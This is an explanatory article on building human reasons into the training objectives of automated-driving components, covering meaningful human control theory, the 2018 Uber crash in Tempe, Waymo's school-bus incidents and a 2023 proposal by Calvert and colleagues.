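# Putting Human Intentions into the Training Objectives of Automated-Driving Components

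## How driving components are trained, and what "human reasons" means

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together drive a road vehicle for all or part of a trip. Engineers write some of the software as rules. The rest consists of learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data or experience. Training repeatedly adjusts a component's internal numbers to improve a score, called the objective function. The component becomes good at whatever that function measures, so the choice of objective strongly affects how the car drives. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, look for human reasons in what the vehicle optimises and in the constraints on it.

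"Human reasons" is a term from philosophy that was used in a dispute about weapons before it was applied to road traffic. It is easier to understand once you know what a car's components currently learn to do.

### A cyclist on a narrow road

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, showed 18 experts on automated vehicles a video of a morning commute. The passenger has an important meeting and will arrive on time if the car keeps its speed. A cyclist ahead is riding at half that speed. The opposite lane is empty for the moment, but the car is not allowed to cross the solid double yellow lines, and no safe passing zone is in view.

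The first stage, sensing, turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder) into a description of the road and the objects on it, such as a 3D box labelled "cyclist". Prediction then estimates where the cyclist will be over the next few seconds. A planner chooses the car's trajectory (its path and timing), such as staying behind the cyclist or pulling out to pass. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Planning and control together make up action-response. In many cars, control is a conventional feedback rule with no learning, while the earlier stages rely heavily on training. The example car in *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) has learned components for recognising objects and predicting behaviour, both trained on data from tests on public roads.

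The detector, the component that finds objects, learns from recorded images and laser scans on which people have drawn a box around each object and named it. Its objective is a loss, the name for an objective function that training pushes down. A simple version is:

L = (1/N) Σ [ −ln p + λ·d ]

The sum runs over the N labelled objects. For each object, p is the probability that the detector gave to the correct label, d measures the mismatch between the detector's box and the human-drawn one, and λ is a weight that the engineers choose. If the correct label is "cyclist", the first term is about 0.1 when the detector gives that label a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 when it gives it only 0.1. Working detectors are trained with further terms, for instance for false alarms, but the principle is the same. The formula contains nothing about the drive itself, so a cyclist directly in front of the car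 and one on a separate path across a canal carry equal weight.

Training a prediction model requires no hand-drawn labels, because the recording shows where each cyclist went. Engineers give the model the first few seconds of a recorded scene and have it forecast the next few. The loss is typically the average distance between the forecast and recorded positions. Recorded cyclists mostly ride straight on, so a model that always forecasts a straight line can score well. But it will be wrong when a cyclist swerves round a pothole, which is when an overtaking car most needs an accurate forecast.

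A planner can learn in the same way, with the recorded path of a human driver as its target. This is imitation learning. The main alternative, reinforcement learning, has no target path. The planner tries out manoeuvres, usually in simulation, and collects points. The points are its reward, the name for an objective function that training pushes up, and the total over a drive is:

R = Σ γᵗ·rₜ  (t = 0, 1, …, T)

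Here rₜ is the reward at time step t, T is the last step of the drive, and γ is a number at or just below 1. When γ is below 1, earlier rewards count slightly more than later ones.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a total determines whether the planner passes the cyclist. The car earns 1 point per metre of progress, loses 50 for crossing the double line and loses 10,000 for a collision, with γ set to 1. The car travels at 10 metres per second and the cyclist at 5. Over 20 seconds, staying behind earns 100 points. Passing earns 200 for progress, minus 50 for crossing the line and an average of 10 for a one-in-a-thousand risk of collision, which leaves 140. The planner therefore learns to pass. If the penalty for crossing the line were 200, it would learn to wait. Whoever sets that penalty is judging how much obeying the law matters relative to a passenger's time, whether or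 not they realize it.

All of these objectives are proxies, measurable quantities that training optimises in place of what people want. People want the car to notice whatever matters for safe driving, but training scores the detector on how well it matches boxes. It scores the planner on closeness to a recorded path, or by points, when what people want is considerate and lawful driving. A proxy works as long as it rises and falls with what it stands for. This also applies when engineers merge the stages and train a single network from camera image to trajectory.

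### Meaningful human control

In March 2013 a British defence minister assured parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on the control of weapons, argued in *Killer Robots* (2013) that this assurance was inadequate. A human sets the parameters of any mission, so even a fully autonomous weapon could be described as under human control. The organisation asked for *meaningful* human control over each individual attack: the people responsible should have adequate information about the target and its surroundings and be accountable for the outcome, and a human operator should start the attack by a positive action.

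The phrase "meaningful human control" became popular before people agreed on what it meant. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, credits Article 36 with coining it and records that many states welcomed it at a meeting in May 2014. By then speakers were often dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear what humans were supposed to control. UNIDIR also found two incompatible readings of "control". Some thought an operator must monitor the system and make every critical decision, while others thought good design was enough if the system worked reliably and predictably. Only the second reading is useful for a car with nobody at the wheel, and applying it requires an account of what the design has to achieve.

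Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) based *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* on a theory of personal responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons. They extended the theory from a single mind to a whole system of people and machines, and arrived at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

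The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between the person and the effect. In the strict sense used here, which comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, a system responds to reasons if its behaviour would have been different to match had the reasons or the facts been different. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to the mercury in a thermometer, which moves with temperature but not with humidity. Good results are therefore not enough to establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very successfully because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A detector that had learned to find cyclists by the painted cycle lane underneath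 them would have the same defect, and nobody would notice until the car reached a road without a cycle lane.

A driving system has to track both facts and reasons. For example, it must detect a cyclist and then behave as the relevant people have reason to want. A car could detect the cyclist perfectly and still pass dangerously close.

The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for it. The condition is modeled on the case of a drunk driver, who is incapable at the moment of the crash but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. If the programmers know the machine's limits but think its use is someone else's responsibility, while the users accept responsibility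 but overestimate the machine, nobody satisfies the condition. Researchers call the result a responsibility gap.

Neither condition guarantees good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a weapon can be under meaningful human control while it carries out its commander's unlawful plan. They also leave open whose reasons count, because that is a normative question each field has to answer for itself. For cars, they suggest compliance with all the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but not with one driver's private interpretation of either. A car that followed this literally would stay behind the cyclist until the double line ended.

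Researchers still use the two conditions. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a driving-simulator study of overtaking, starts from them and compares drivers' reports about their control with measurements of their behaviour.

### From values to steering: the scale of reasons

The phrase "relevant human reasons" is too vague to guide design. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) sets out to order these reasons, starting from a model that traffic engineers already knew. The model, published by the psychologist John Michon in 1985, divides driving into three levels: strategic planning (where to go and by which route), tactical manoeuvring (whether to overtake) and operational control (steering and braking). Higher levels coordinate and constrain the lower ones.

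Mecacci and Santoni de Sio thought Michon's model too undemanding as an account of control. Under it, a person who only names a destination may count as controlling the car, even without understanding how the car carries out the plan. The model also deals mostly with the driver and leaves out everyone else with a stake in how the car behaves. They therefore extended the scale beyond the driver's plans to norms and values, using work in the philosophy of action that treats rules as reasons too. The extended scale runs from distal reasons, which are remote from the car's behaviour and usually complex, to proximal reasons, which are close to it and simple. A vehicle that steers right may be responding at once to the intention to steer right, the intention to leave the highway, the plan to get home, and the hope of being rested for work tomorrow.

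| Position on the scale | Typical holder | Example with the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Values and norms (most distal) | Society, lawmakers | Do not endanger cyclists; do not cross a solid double line |
| Plans (Michon's strategic level) | Driver or passenger | Reach the office in time for the meeting |
| Manoeuvres (tactical level) | Driver, nearby road users | Overtake, or stay behind with a wide gap |
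| Immediate actions (operational level, most proximal) | Driver | Change lane now; brake |

The scale is continuous, and the rows divide it only for convenience. What matters is the relative position of two reasons, not the absolute delay. In an example from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, a rover on Mars responds to a steering command about 14 minutes late and is still responding to a proximal reason.

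Mecacci and Santoni de Sio used the scale to analyse the fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla Model S, in which the car, on "autopilot", drove into a lorry crossing its path. The car responded to proximal reasons, since it would have slowed if the driver had braked. But the driver also intended to arrive safely, and the car was not equipped to respond to that intention. Its sensors missed the lorry, and it had no strategy for a driver who failed to react to warnings, such as slowing down gradually and stopping in the emergency lane. They conclude that better automation can increase meaningful human control, provided it makes the car more responsive to the relevant reasons, and that more human intervention does not always increase it.

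Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also sketched a simple policy. The car responds to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one, and among the remaining reasons it responds to the most proximal. In the cyclist example, the passenger's wish to pull out conflicts with the law on double lines, so the car waits. They offer this as one policy among several, one that favours safety and social rules over individual freedom. Not all the experts interviewed by Suryana and colleagues would have accepted it, because although they consistently put safety first, they allowed some flexibility about traffic rules depending on the situation. The scale shows how far a reason lies from the behaviour, but it does not set the reason's weight, which a reward function must specify as a number for each term.

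### Reasons, intentions and preferences

The Delft researchers who developed this theory use "reason" broadly. In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) count all of a person's intentions, goals and plans as reasons. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, objects that an intention is, strictly speaking, not a reason. He separates normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of doing something, from motivating reasons, which are the beliefs and desires that people act on. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because they believe it will rain has a motivating reason, but lacks the normative reason if the day stays dry.

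The difference between tracking a driver's intentions and tracking normative reasons can determine whether there is a crash. Suppose a driver believes the opposite lane is clear and intends to overtake, but a van is coming round the bend. A car that tracked the intention would pull out, while one that tracked normative reasons would stay in its lane, because the van is a reason against overtaking whether or not the driver knows about it. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking has to mean tracking normative reasons. Theories of responsibility were built to explain why people with an addiction lack control, and such people often act on their desires but fail to respond to good reasons to stop. Veluwenkamp keeps the scale and asks only that designers use normative reasons at every level.

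His argument seems right, but usage still varies. Suryana and colleagues adopt his definition in their method but list "intentions" among the human reasons in their abstract. In this literature, "human reason" in practice means any consideration a person has for or against a way of driving, such as safety, legality or saving time. An intention is what the person has decided to do, such as take the next exit, and most authors treat it as one kind of reason.

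A preference carries less information than either. It ranks one option above another, as when a passenger watches recordings of two drives and picks the second, but it does not include the reason. One passenger may pick the drive that stays behind the cyclist because it is lawful and another because it is smooth, and they will choose differently when the lawful option is the jerky one.

Recorded driving has a related weakness as training material. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report preliminary results in which drivers' intentions did not necessarily match their later actions. A planner that learns to copy human trajectories also learns the actions drivers did not intend.

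## The fatal crash in Tempe in 2018: what the detector and the braking logic were built to do

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself while an employee in the driver's seat supervised. Its sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet (107 metres) away.

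The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed those seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The reconstruction is detailed enough to identify the steps where a reason that would lead a person to slow down had no effect on the car.

### The last 5.6 seconds

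Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a goal typical of that class and from the object's tracking history (the positions where the sensors had already detected it). For example, it generally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane.

Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's tracking history. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", so it treated them as stationary and disregarded them unless they were directly in the car's path. It assigned pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crosswalk. It could still use a pedestrian's measured speed to predict that they would cross elsewhere, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

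| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
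| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; no room left to steer round; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alert sounds; car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

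Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of the predicted paths entered the car's lane, although the woman was walking towards it. Each time her classification changed, the software had no earlier positions from which to work out her movement, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When the classification stayed the same for a moment, it predicted that she would move along the lane with the traffic. A steadier classifier might have helped little if it had settled on "vehicle" or "bicycle". The car lost some speed only because it was due to turn right at the next intersection.

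The braking logic activated 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. If braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision after the delay, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

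The car would probably have hit her even without the delay. Avoiding the collision already required harder braking than Uber's limits allowed. At 5 m/s³, going from no braking to 7 m/s² takes 1.4 seconds, and only 1.2 seconds remained. Braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed, but the car had lost its chance to stop in time during the four seconds of wrong predictions.

### The safety driver

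Uber relied mainly on the operator to deal with emergencies, yet the software gave no alert when the delay began. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and up again about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking in time.

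The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system. It listed several contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against operator complacency. The others were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

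The operator was trained, knew how the system worked and had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Research that the NTSB reviewed consistently found that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, use similar evidence to question whether drivers in such cars can satisfy the tracing condition, since they may overestimate their ability to intervene.

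### Where human reasons dropped out

Arizona law requires pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk to yield to vehicles, but it also requires drivers to take due care to avoid colliding with any pedestrian on any roadway. Uber's prediction design was consistent with the pedestrian's duty to yield but made little provision for the driver's duty of care. Uber had reason to expect jaywalkers. It trained its operators to look out for them, operators told investigators that they met them routinely, and the company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

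Most human drivers treat an unidentified object in the next lane as a reason to slow down, but Uber's software disregarded an object classed as "other" until it was in the car's path. The software also discarded the object's tracking history each time it changed the object's class, so it lost the information, recorded by the sensors, that something was moving sideways towards the car's lane.

In the last fifth of a second, the software did not brake hard to lessen the impact on the person either, because it was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether.

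Uber told NTSB that the one-second delay was meant to prevent false alarms from causing unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, which can themselves be dangerous. Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, and in 25 of these another vehicle struck the test car from behind. NTSB does not say whether unnecessary braking contributed to any of them. In choosing one second, Uber judged how much protection in a real emergency to give up for fewer false alarms. Setting the penalty for crossing a double line in a reward function requires the same sort of judgement.

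Calvert and colleagues concluded that the car failed the tracking condition because it did not brake or swerve when moral, social and legal reasons all called for it. Using figures that predate the final report, they wrote that the car detected the pedestrian and then ignored her as an anomaly. The final report supports their conclusion but describes a different mechanism, in which the software followed her until the impact and kept predicting the wrong path.

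### Learned components, written rules and company decisions

Nothing published about the crash establishes that a training objective was at fault. The NTSB mentions machine learning only as a general feature of developing automated cars, and does not say which of Uber's components were learned or what loss or reward Uber used to train them. The unstable labels may have come from a learned detector, but the public record does not confirm this.

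The braking logic is much clearer. Uber chose the one-second delay, the two limits and the rule against braking hard just to soften a collision, with exact thresholds and a stated purpose. NTSB also treats the discarded history and the missing goal for jaywalkers as features of the design. Uber's engineers had decided what information would be used to predict paths, whatever the prediction method was.

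Other failures were organisational. Uber deactivated Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. In autumn 2017 Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one. It rarely reviewed the video of its operators, and it had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

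A better training objective for the detector, such as one that weights errors by the danger they cause, could have made its classifications more stable, but it would not have changed the braking rules or put a second person in the car. Most of the omissions that investigators could identify in Tempe were in the constraints on the car, where Calvert, Johnsen and George also look for human reasons.

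### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then the software could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, and it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. Uber had phased out the delay and raised the limit on how fast deceleration could change from 5 to 20 m/s³. The car now braked in an emergency even when braking could only make a crash less severe. Uber had also moved its own radars to another frequency, and Volvo's safety systems now stayed on.

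Uber also set up a separate safety department, put two people in each car again, and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds.

When Uber ran a September 2018 version of the software on the circumstances of the crash, the software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking with more than 4 seconds left, which prevented the collision. This does not show which change made the difference, because that version also contained changes beyond those described here, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but that result applies to speeds up to 25 mph, and the car in Tempe was travelling at about 44 mph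 when it detected the woman.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

The design in Tempe made too little provision for a relevant reason, whereas in a more recent case the car's design included the relevant reason but gave priority to another. On 22 September 2025, a driverless car operated by Alphabet's Waymo came out of a side street in Atlanta and stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. The car then drove round the front of the bus, near the children getting off, and along the other side past the stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, described the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) when it opened an investigation that October.

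Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a recall notice filed with the regulator, NHTSA. Its cars had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including public and school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the way.

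Not holding up a bus and staying stopped while children cross are both good aims, but the software prioritized the wrong one. The rule was not new, but the predictions that triggered it had changed, so an engineer who reviewed only the rule would have missed the change. Waymo does not say whether the new prediction method was learned or, if it was, what its training objective was.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November 2025, it installed an update that prevented the cars from prioritizing clearing the way over remaining stationary for a school bus.

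By January 2026 the company had received at least four more violations in Austin, Texas, CBS News reported in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo told CBS that its performance had improved materially since the update and that it was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

One of the later incidents had a different cause from the one in the recall notice. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop. The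 Waymo car had stopped correctly, and asking a human made it less responsive to the reason for stopping because the human's answer was wrong.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened another inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after the company said the update was complete. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the regulator will assess whether the remedy was adequate and determine what caused the later incidents.

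## The 2023 proposal to put human reasons into training objectives

Uber and Waymo corrected their cars after incidents on public roads. In their 2023 chapter, Calvert and colleagues propose intervening earlier, when engineers choose a learned component's training objective.

The proposal comes from "Self-learning automated vehicles", the last of three cases in the chapter. The other two cases concern distracted and untrained drivers, while this one, about two pages long, is about whether the car itself tracks human reasons. According to the chapter, the objective functions used in sensing and action-response can be improved "through integration of human intentions and reasons", or designed to correlate directly with human reasons.

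### The argument

The authors begin by observing that learned components pursue narrow goals that engineers can measure, such as a minimum level of detection accuracy, and they say this makes a lot of sense. One of their examples is a neural network that steers a car out of an emergency when a human would have only seconds to take over. Its goals are to avoid the collision and keep the car stable, which people also want. The authors accept that a system that avoids collisions or reads the road correctly will generally satisfy common human reasons.

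A component can reach its goal while the car does something nobody wanted. The 2023 proposal mentions cars that misidentified a crossing truck and an approaching tunnel. It assumes that the software labelled its input correctly, given its training, but that the input was too distorted for it to get the scene right. The label was then not a useful guide to what the car should do next.

Human reasons apply to the drive as a whole, but each component has its own objective, so good scores on all of them do not guarantee a good drive. The 2023 proposal concludes that objectives should contain human reasons or correlate with them, and that these reasons must pass through the whole chain from sensing to steering. It also calls for a built-in check against a basic set of human reasons and a buffer for any remaining difference.

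Human reasons would belong in the planner alone if detectors were perfect, but they also matter in training a real detector because it makes mistakes. Its loss determines how training trades some mistakes against others, such as missed cyclists against false alarms. A planner designed to account for human reasons is also of little use if an earlier component has lost the information it needs, as happened in Tempe when the software discarded the pedestrian's tracking history.

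### Integration and correlation

The chapter does not illustrate the two routes, but the planner in the cyclist example can. Under its reward, passing scored 140 points and staying behind scored 100. This reward gives the cyclist only as much room as it takes to keep the risk of a collision low. Suppose the designers also want the cyclist to feel safe. (The numbers are again invented.)

Integration adds a term representing that reason to the training objective. For example, the planner might lose 30 points for every second the car spends within 1.5 metres of the cyclist. To get past, the car has to gain about 10 metres on the cyclist, which takes 2 seconds at a speed difference of 5 metres per second. A close pass then loses 60 points and scores 80, while a wide pass still scores 140. The planner learns to pass wide when there is room and otherwise to wait.

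Under correlation, designers leave the human reason out of the formula and reward something that varies with it. Suppose that, in recordings of human driving, people who give cyclists plenty of room also steer early and gently, while those who squeeze past tend to brake and swerve. The designers could then reward smoothness, which the car's own motion sensors can measure. At first the planner would become smoother and more considerate. But the smoothest way past a cyclist is a straight line, and with enough training the planner will find it and brush past the handlebars. The correlation held in the recordings only because no human had driven like that. Strong optimisation finds such exceptions because it searches for high scores wherever they are. An audit of nineteen published reward functions for learned driving found related weaknesses.

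Integration can also go wrong if the designers include the cyclist's concern about distance but forget the one about speed, because the objective can then reward fast, close passes. Where the road is too narrow for a wide pass, the planner can halve its penalty by doubling the speed difference between the car and the cyclist. The car is then close to the cyclist for 1 second and, if the risk of a collision stays the same, scores 110, a better score than waiting gets.

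The two routes therefore differ less than their names suggest. A ban on crossing a double line can go into a reward almost as lawmakers wrote it, but whoever integrates a cyclist's feeling of safety has to pick a measurable stand-in, here the seconds spent within 1.5 metres. Integration has the advantage that anyone who reads the reward can see which reason the term stands for, how much it weighs and what it leaves out.

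Good correlates are also hard to find. In the simulator study *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, by Calvert, George and others, 24 drivers shared the steering with an automated system and rated the experience after each trial. The researchers confirmed one of 15 predicted links between these ratings and measurements of the driving: drivers felt that the car understood them better when they and the automation worked against each other less at the steering wheel. Contrary to another prediction, drivers reported more control when they reacted later to a failure of the automation. A designer who used the feeling of control as a stand-in for actual control could end up rewarding slow reactions.

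Even the confirmed link is weak evidence of tracking, because the automation followed a pre-recorded path and did not adapt to the drivers. Drivers could feel understood by a system that was not responding to their intentions. The sample was small and came from one university, so the researchers may have missed other links. They also did not train a system on any of these measures, which would be the proper test of a correlate.

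### Who changes the objective

Calvert and colleagues distinguish two ways a car can come to follow human reasons better. In "explicit distal updating", someone at a distance from the drive, such as a designer or regulator, deliberately changes the software or the driver's training. In "implicit proximal updating", the car or the driver learns from experience on the road. For example, after nearly hitting a vehicle that braked hard, either may learn to leave more distance.

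The chapter's distraction case shows how explicit updates come about. From the end of 2020, Tesla allowed video games on the central screen of moving cars. Tesla said the games were only for passengers, but nothing stopped drivers from playing. NHTSA opened an investigation in late 2021, and within a week Tesla had locked the games while the car was in motion. Mercedes-Benz discovered that some of its cars could show television and web pages to drivers, reported the problem itself, and recalled the cars.

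Adding a human reason to an objective requires an explicit update of this kind, because learning on the road only improves the car's score on the objective it already has. In the cyclist example, the original reward penalizes only collisions, so a car that narrowly missed a cyclist would still collect its points and learn to do it again. Human drivers learn to avoid near misses because they are frightening, but a planner does so only if its reward includes a term for them.

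The authors suggest that fully self-driving vehicles may be possible only if the vehicles learn on the road. If so, designers have more reason to get the objective right before a car leaves the factory, because the car will keep optimising it afterwards.

### Would a better objective have helped with the truck and the tunnel?

The chapter cites The Verge's *Tesla didn’t fix an Autopilot problem for three years* (2019) for both examples. The article describes two fatal crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing its path. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio analysed the 2016 crash. The article does not describe a tunnel, and the chapter cites no other source for the tunnel example, so readers can check only the truck example.

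Both crashes look like plain recognition failures. Tesla said that in the 2016 crash the camera did not recognise the white truck against a bright sky. The trade magazine ISHN reported the NTSB's finding that the system "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck". NHTSA found no defect, and noted that carmakers had designed automatic emergency braking up to model year 2016 for rear-end collisions, not to work reliably when another vehicle crosses the car's path. Raj Rajkumar, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Verge that camera software has to be trained on trucks seen from the side, which are much less common on the road than vehicles seen from other angles.

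Adding human reasons to the loss will not teach the detector to find such trucks if the training data contain none. Engineers would need more data or a different sensor. It is also unclear whether these cases show a component reaching its goal, since a detector that misses a truck has failed at its task.

The best reply is that training minimises a detector's average loss, which can be low even if the detector misses nearly every truck seen from the side. Suppose that one labelled object in 100,000 is such a truck, and that the detector gives the correct label a probability of only 0.01. In the simple loss described earlier, the error adds 4.6 to the sum but only about 0.00005 to the average, so correcting it barely improves the result. If designers multiply the weight of objects about to cross the car's path by 1,000, the same error adds about 0.05. The average would rise by roughly as much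 if the detector's confidence in the correct label for every other object fell from 100 to 95 per cent, so the error is now worth correcting. The extra weight expresses a human reason, namely that a truck across the road matters far more than an average object. It works only if the training data include some of these trucks.

Other design choices also involved judgements about what matters. Systems like Autopilot relied mostly on radar to avoid other vehicles, but Rajkumar explained that their software sometimes ignored radar detections so that the car would not slam on the brakes for an overpass. Uber's one-second delay also reduced unnecessary braking at the risk of a late response to a real hazard. In the 2019 crash, according to Tesla's analysis, Autopilot did not treat the truck as a threat because the system was designed for highways with limited access. But the five-mile stretch of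 road had about 34 intersections and private driveways, according to Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020). A human driver would have had good reason to expect crossing traffic there.

The crashes are therefore good examples of cars that failed to track human reasons, but they do not show that a training objective caused the failures. The Verge noted that only Tesla fully understood Autopilot's logic and code, so outsiders cannot separate the effects of the loss, the data and the hand-written filters. The arithmetic above shows that a narrow objective can cause such a failure. Determining how often this happens would require evidence, and the chapter does not survey the objectives that manufacturers use.

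It also gives no formula, algorithm or experiment for either route, and its only equation concerns the buffer. The authors say that human reasons come from society, government and regulators, through public pressure, policy and law, but they do not explain how to weigh reasons that conflict. They acknowledge that every part of their framework needs more detail and leave this to the designers of particular systems. At times they also use "objective function" to mean the aims of a manufacturer's whole design process, and they urge companies to include meaningful human control among those aims. Engineers cannot train a network on that aim until somebody expresses it as a number, although a company can adopt it as a policy.

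A framework can be useful even before anyone has an algorithm for it. Designers can already check which human reason each term in an existing loss or reward represents, and when the score could rise while the car fails to respond to that reason. These checks reveal the faults in the invented cyclist rewards.

### Later work and vehicle regulation

Calvert and colleagues left the case almost unchanged in the publisher's 2024 version. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) extended the two kinds of updating to autonomous systems in general, including medical ones. He did not develop the two routes. He wrote that how a system meets human intentions and reasons is a matter of technical design and outside the paper's scope.

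Other researchers have worked on the choice of trajectory. *CARE-Drive* (2026) credits Suryana and colleagues with showing, in 2025, how a car made of separate modules can select the trajectory that best reflects the reasons of the people involved. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) belongs to the same line of work. Selecting trajectories this way brings human reasons into the car's decisions without changing the training objectives of its learned components. Designers can revise the reasons without retraining anything, but the car can choose only from the trajectories its planner proposes, which depend on what its sensors and detector have picked up.

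The 2023 chapter also encourages governments to consider making meaningful human control a mandatory part of vehicle development, with an enforceable plan at each manufacturer. This was still a distant prospect in 2025, when *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) reported on a workshop with 11 experts from research, industry and government. Participants found existing rules vague and said regulators interpreted them differently. They also saw no clear legal guidance on how to build meaningful human control into a car or assess it. Calvert is more optimistic about the European Union's AI Act because he considers its requirements for human oversight closely aligned with the theory of meaningful human control.

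The workshop's most relevant proposal was to keep certifying cars after they are on the road, including when software updates affect their behaviour. The paper does not discuss training objectives, but retraining a component on a new objective is one such update. Waymo's trouble with school buses after its August 2025 release shows why a regulator would want to retest the whole car after such an update.

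A regulator can run such tests without seeing the loss or reward, which manufacturers may want to keep secret. The simulator study suggests that manufacturers could submit similar experiments when they apply for type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model. It cautions that feeling in control does not prove that a driver is in control, so a regulator would also have to check whether the car's behaviour changes when the reasons change.

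## The buffer between system reasons and human reasons

The only equation in the 2023 chapter sets a target for the designers of an automated car:

Reasons(ADCS) → Reasons(human) + b

The automated driving control system (ADCS) is the software that drives the car, and its reasons are the considerations the car in fact acts on. The arrow appears to mean "should approach", and b is a buffer for any remaining difference between the system's reasons and humans' reasons. Calvert and colleagues write that a buffer can take many forms, such as allowing extra time for handing over control or asking the driver or occupant for confirmation. They do not say how large a buffer should be.

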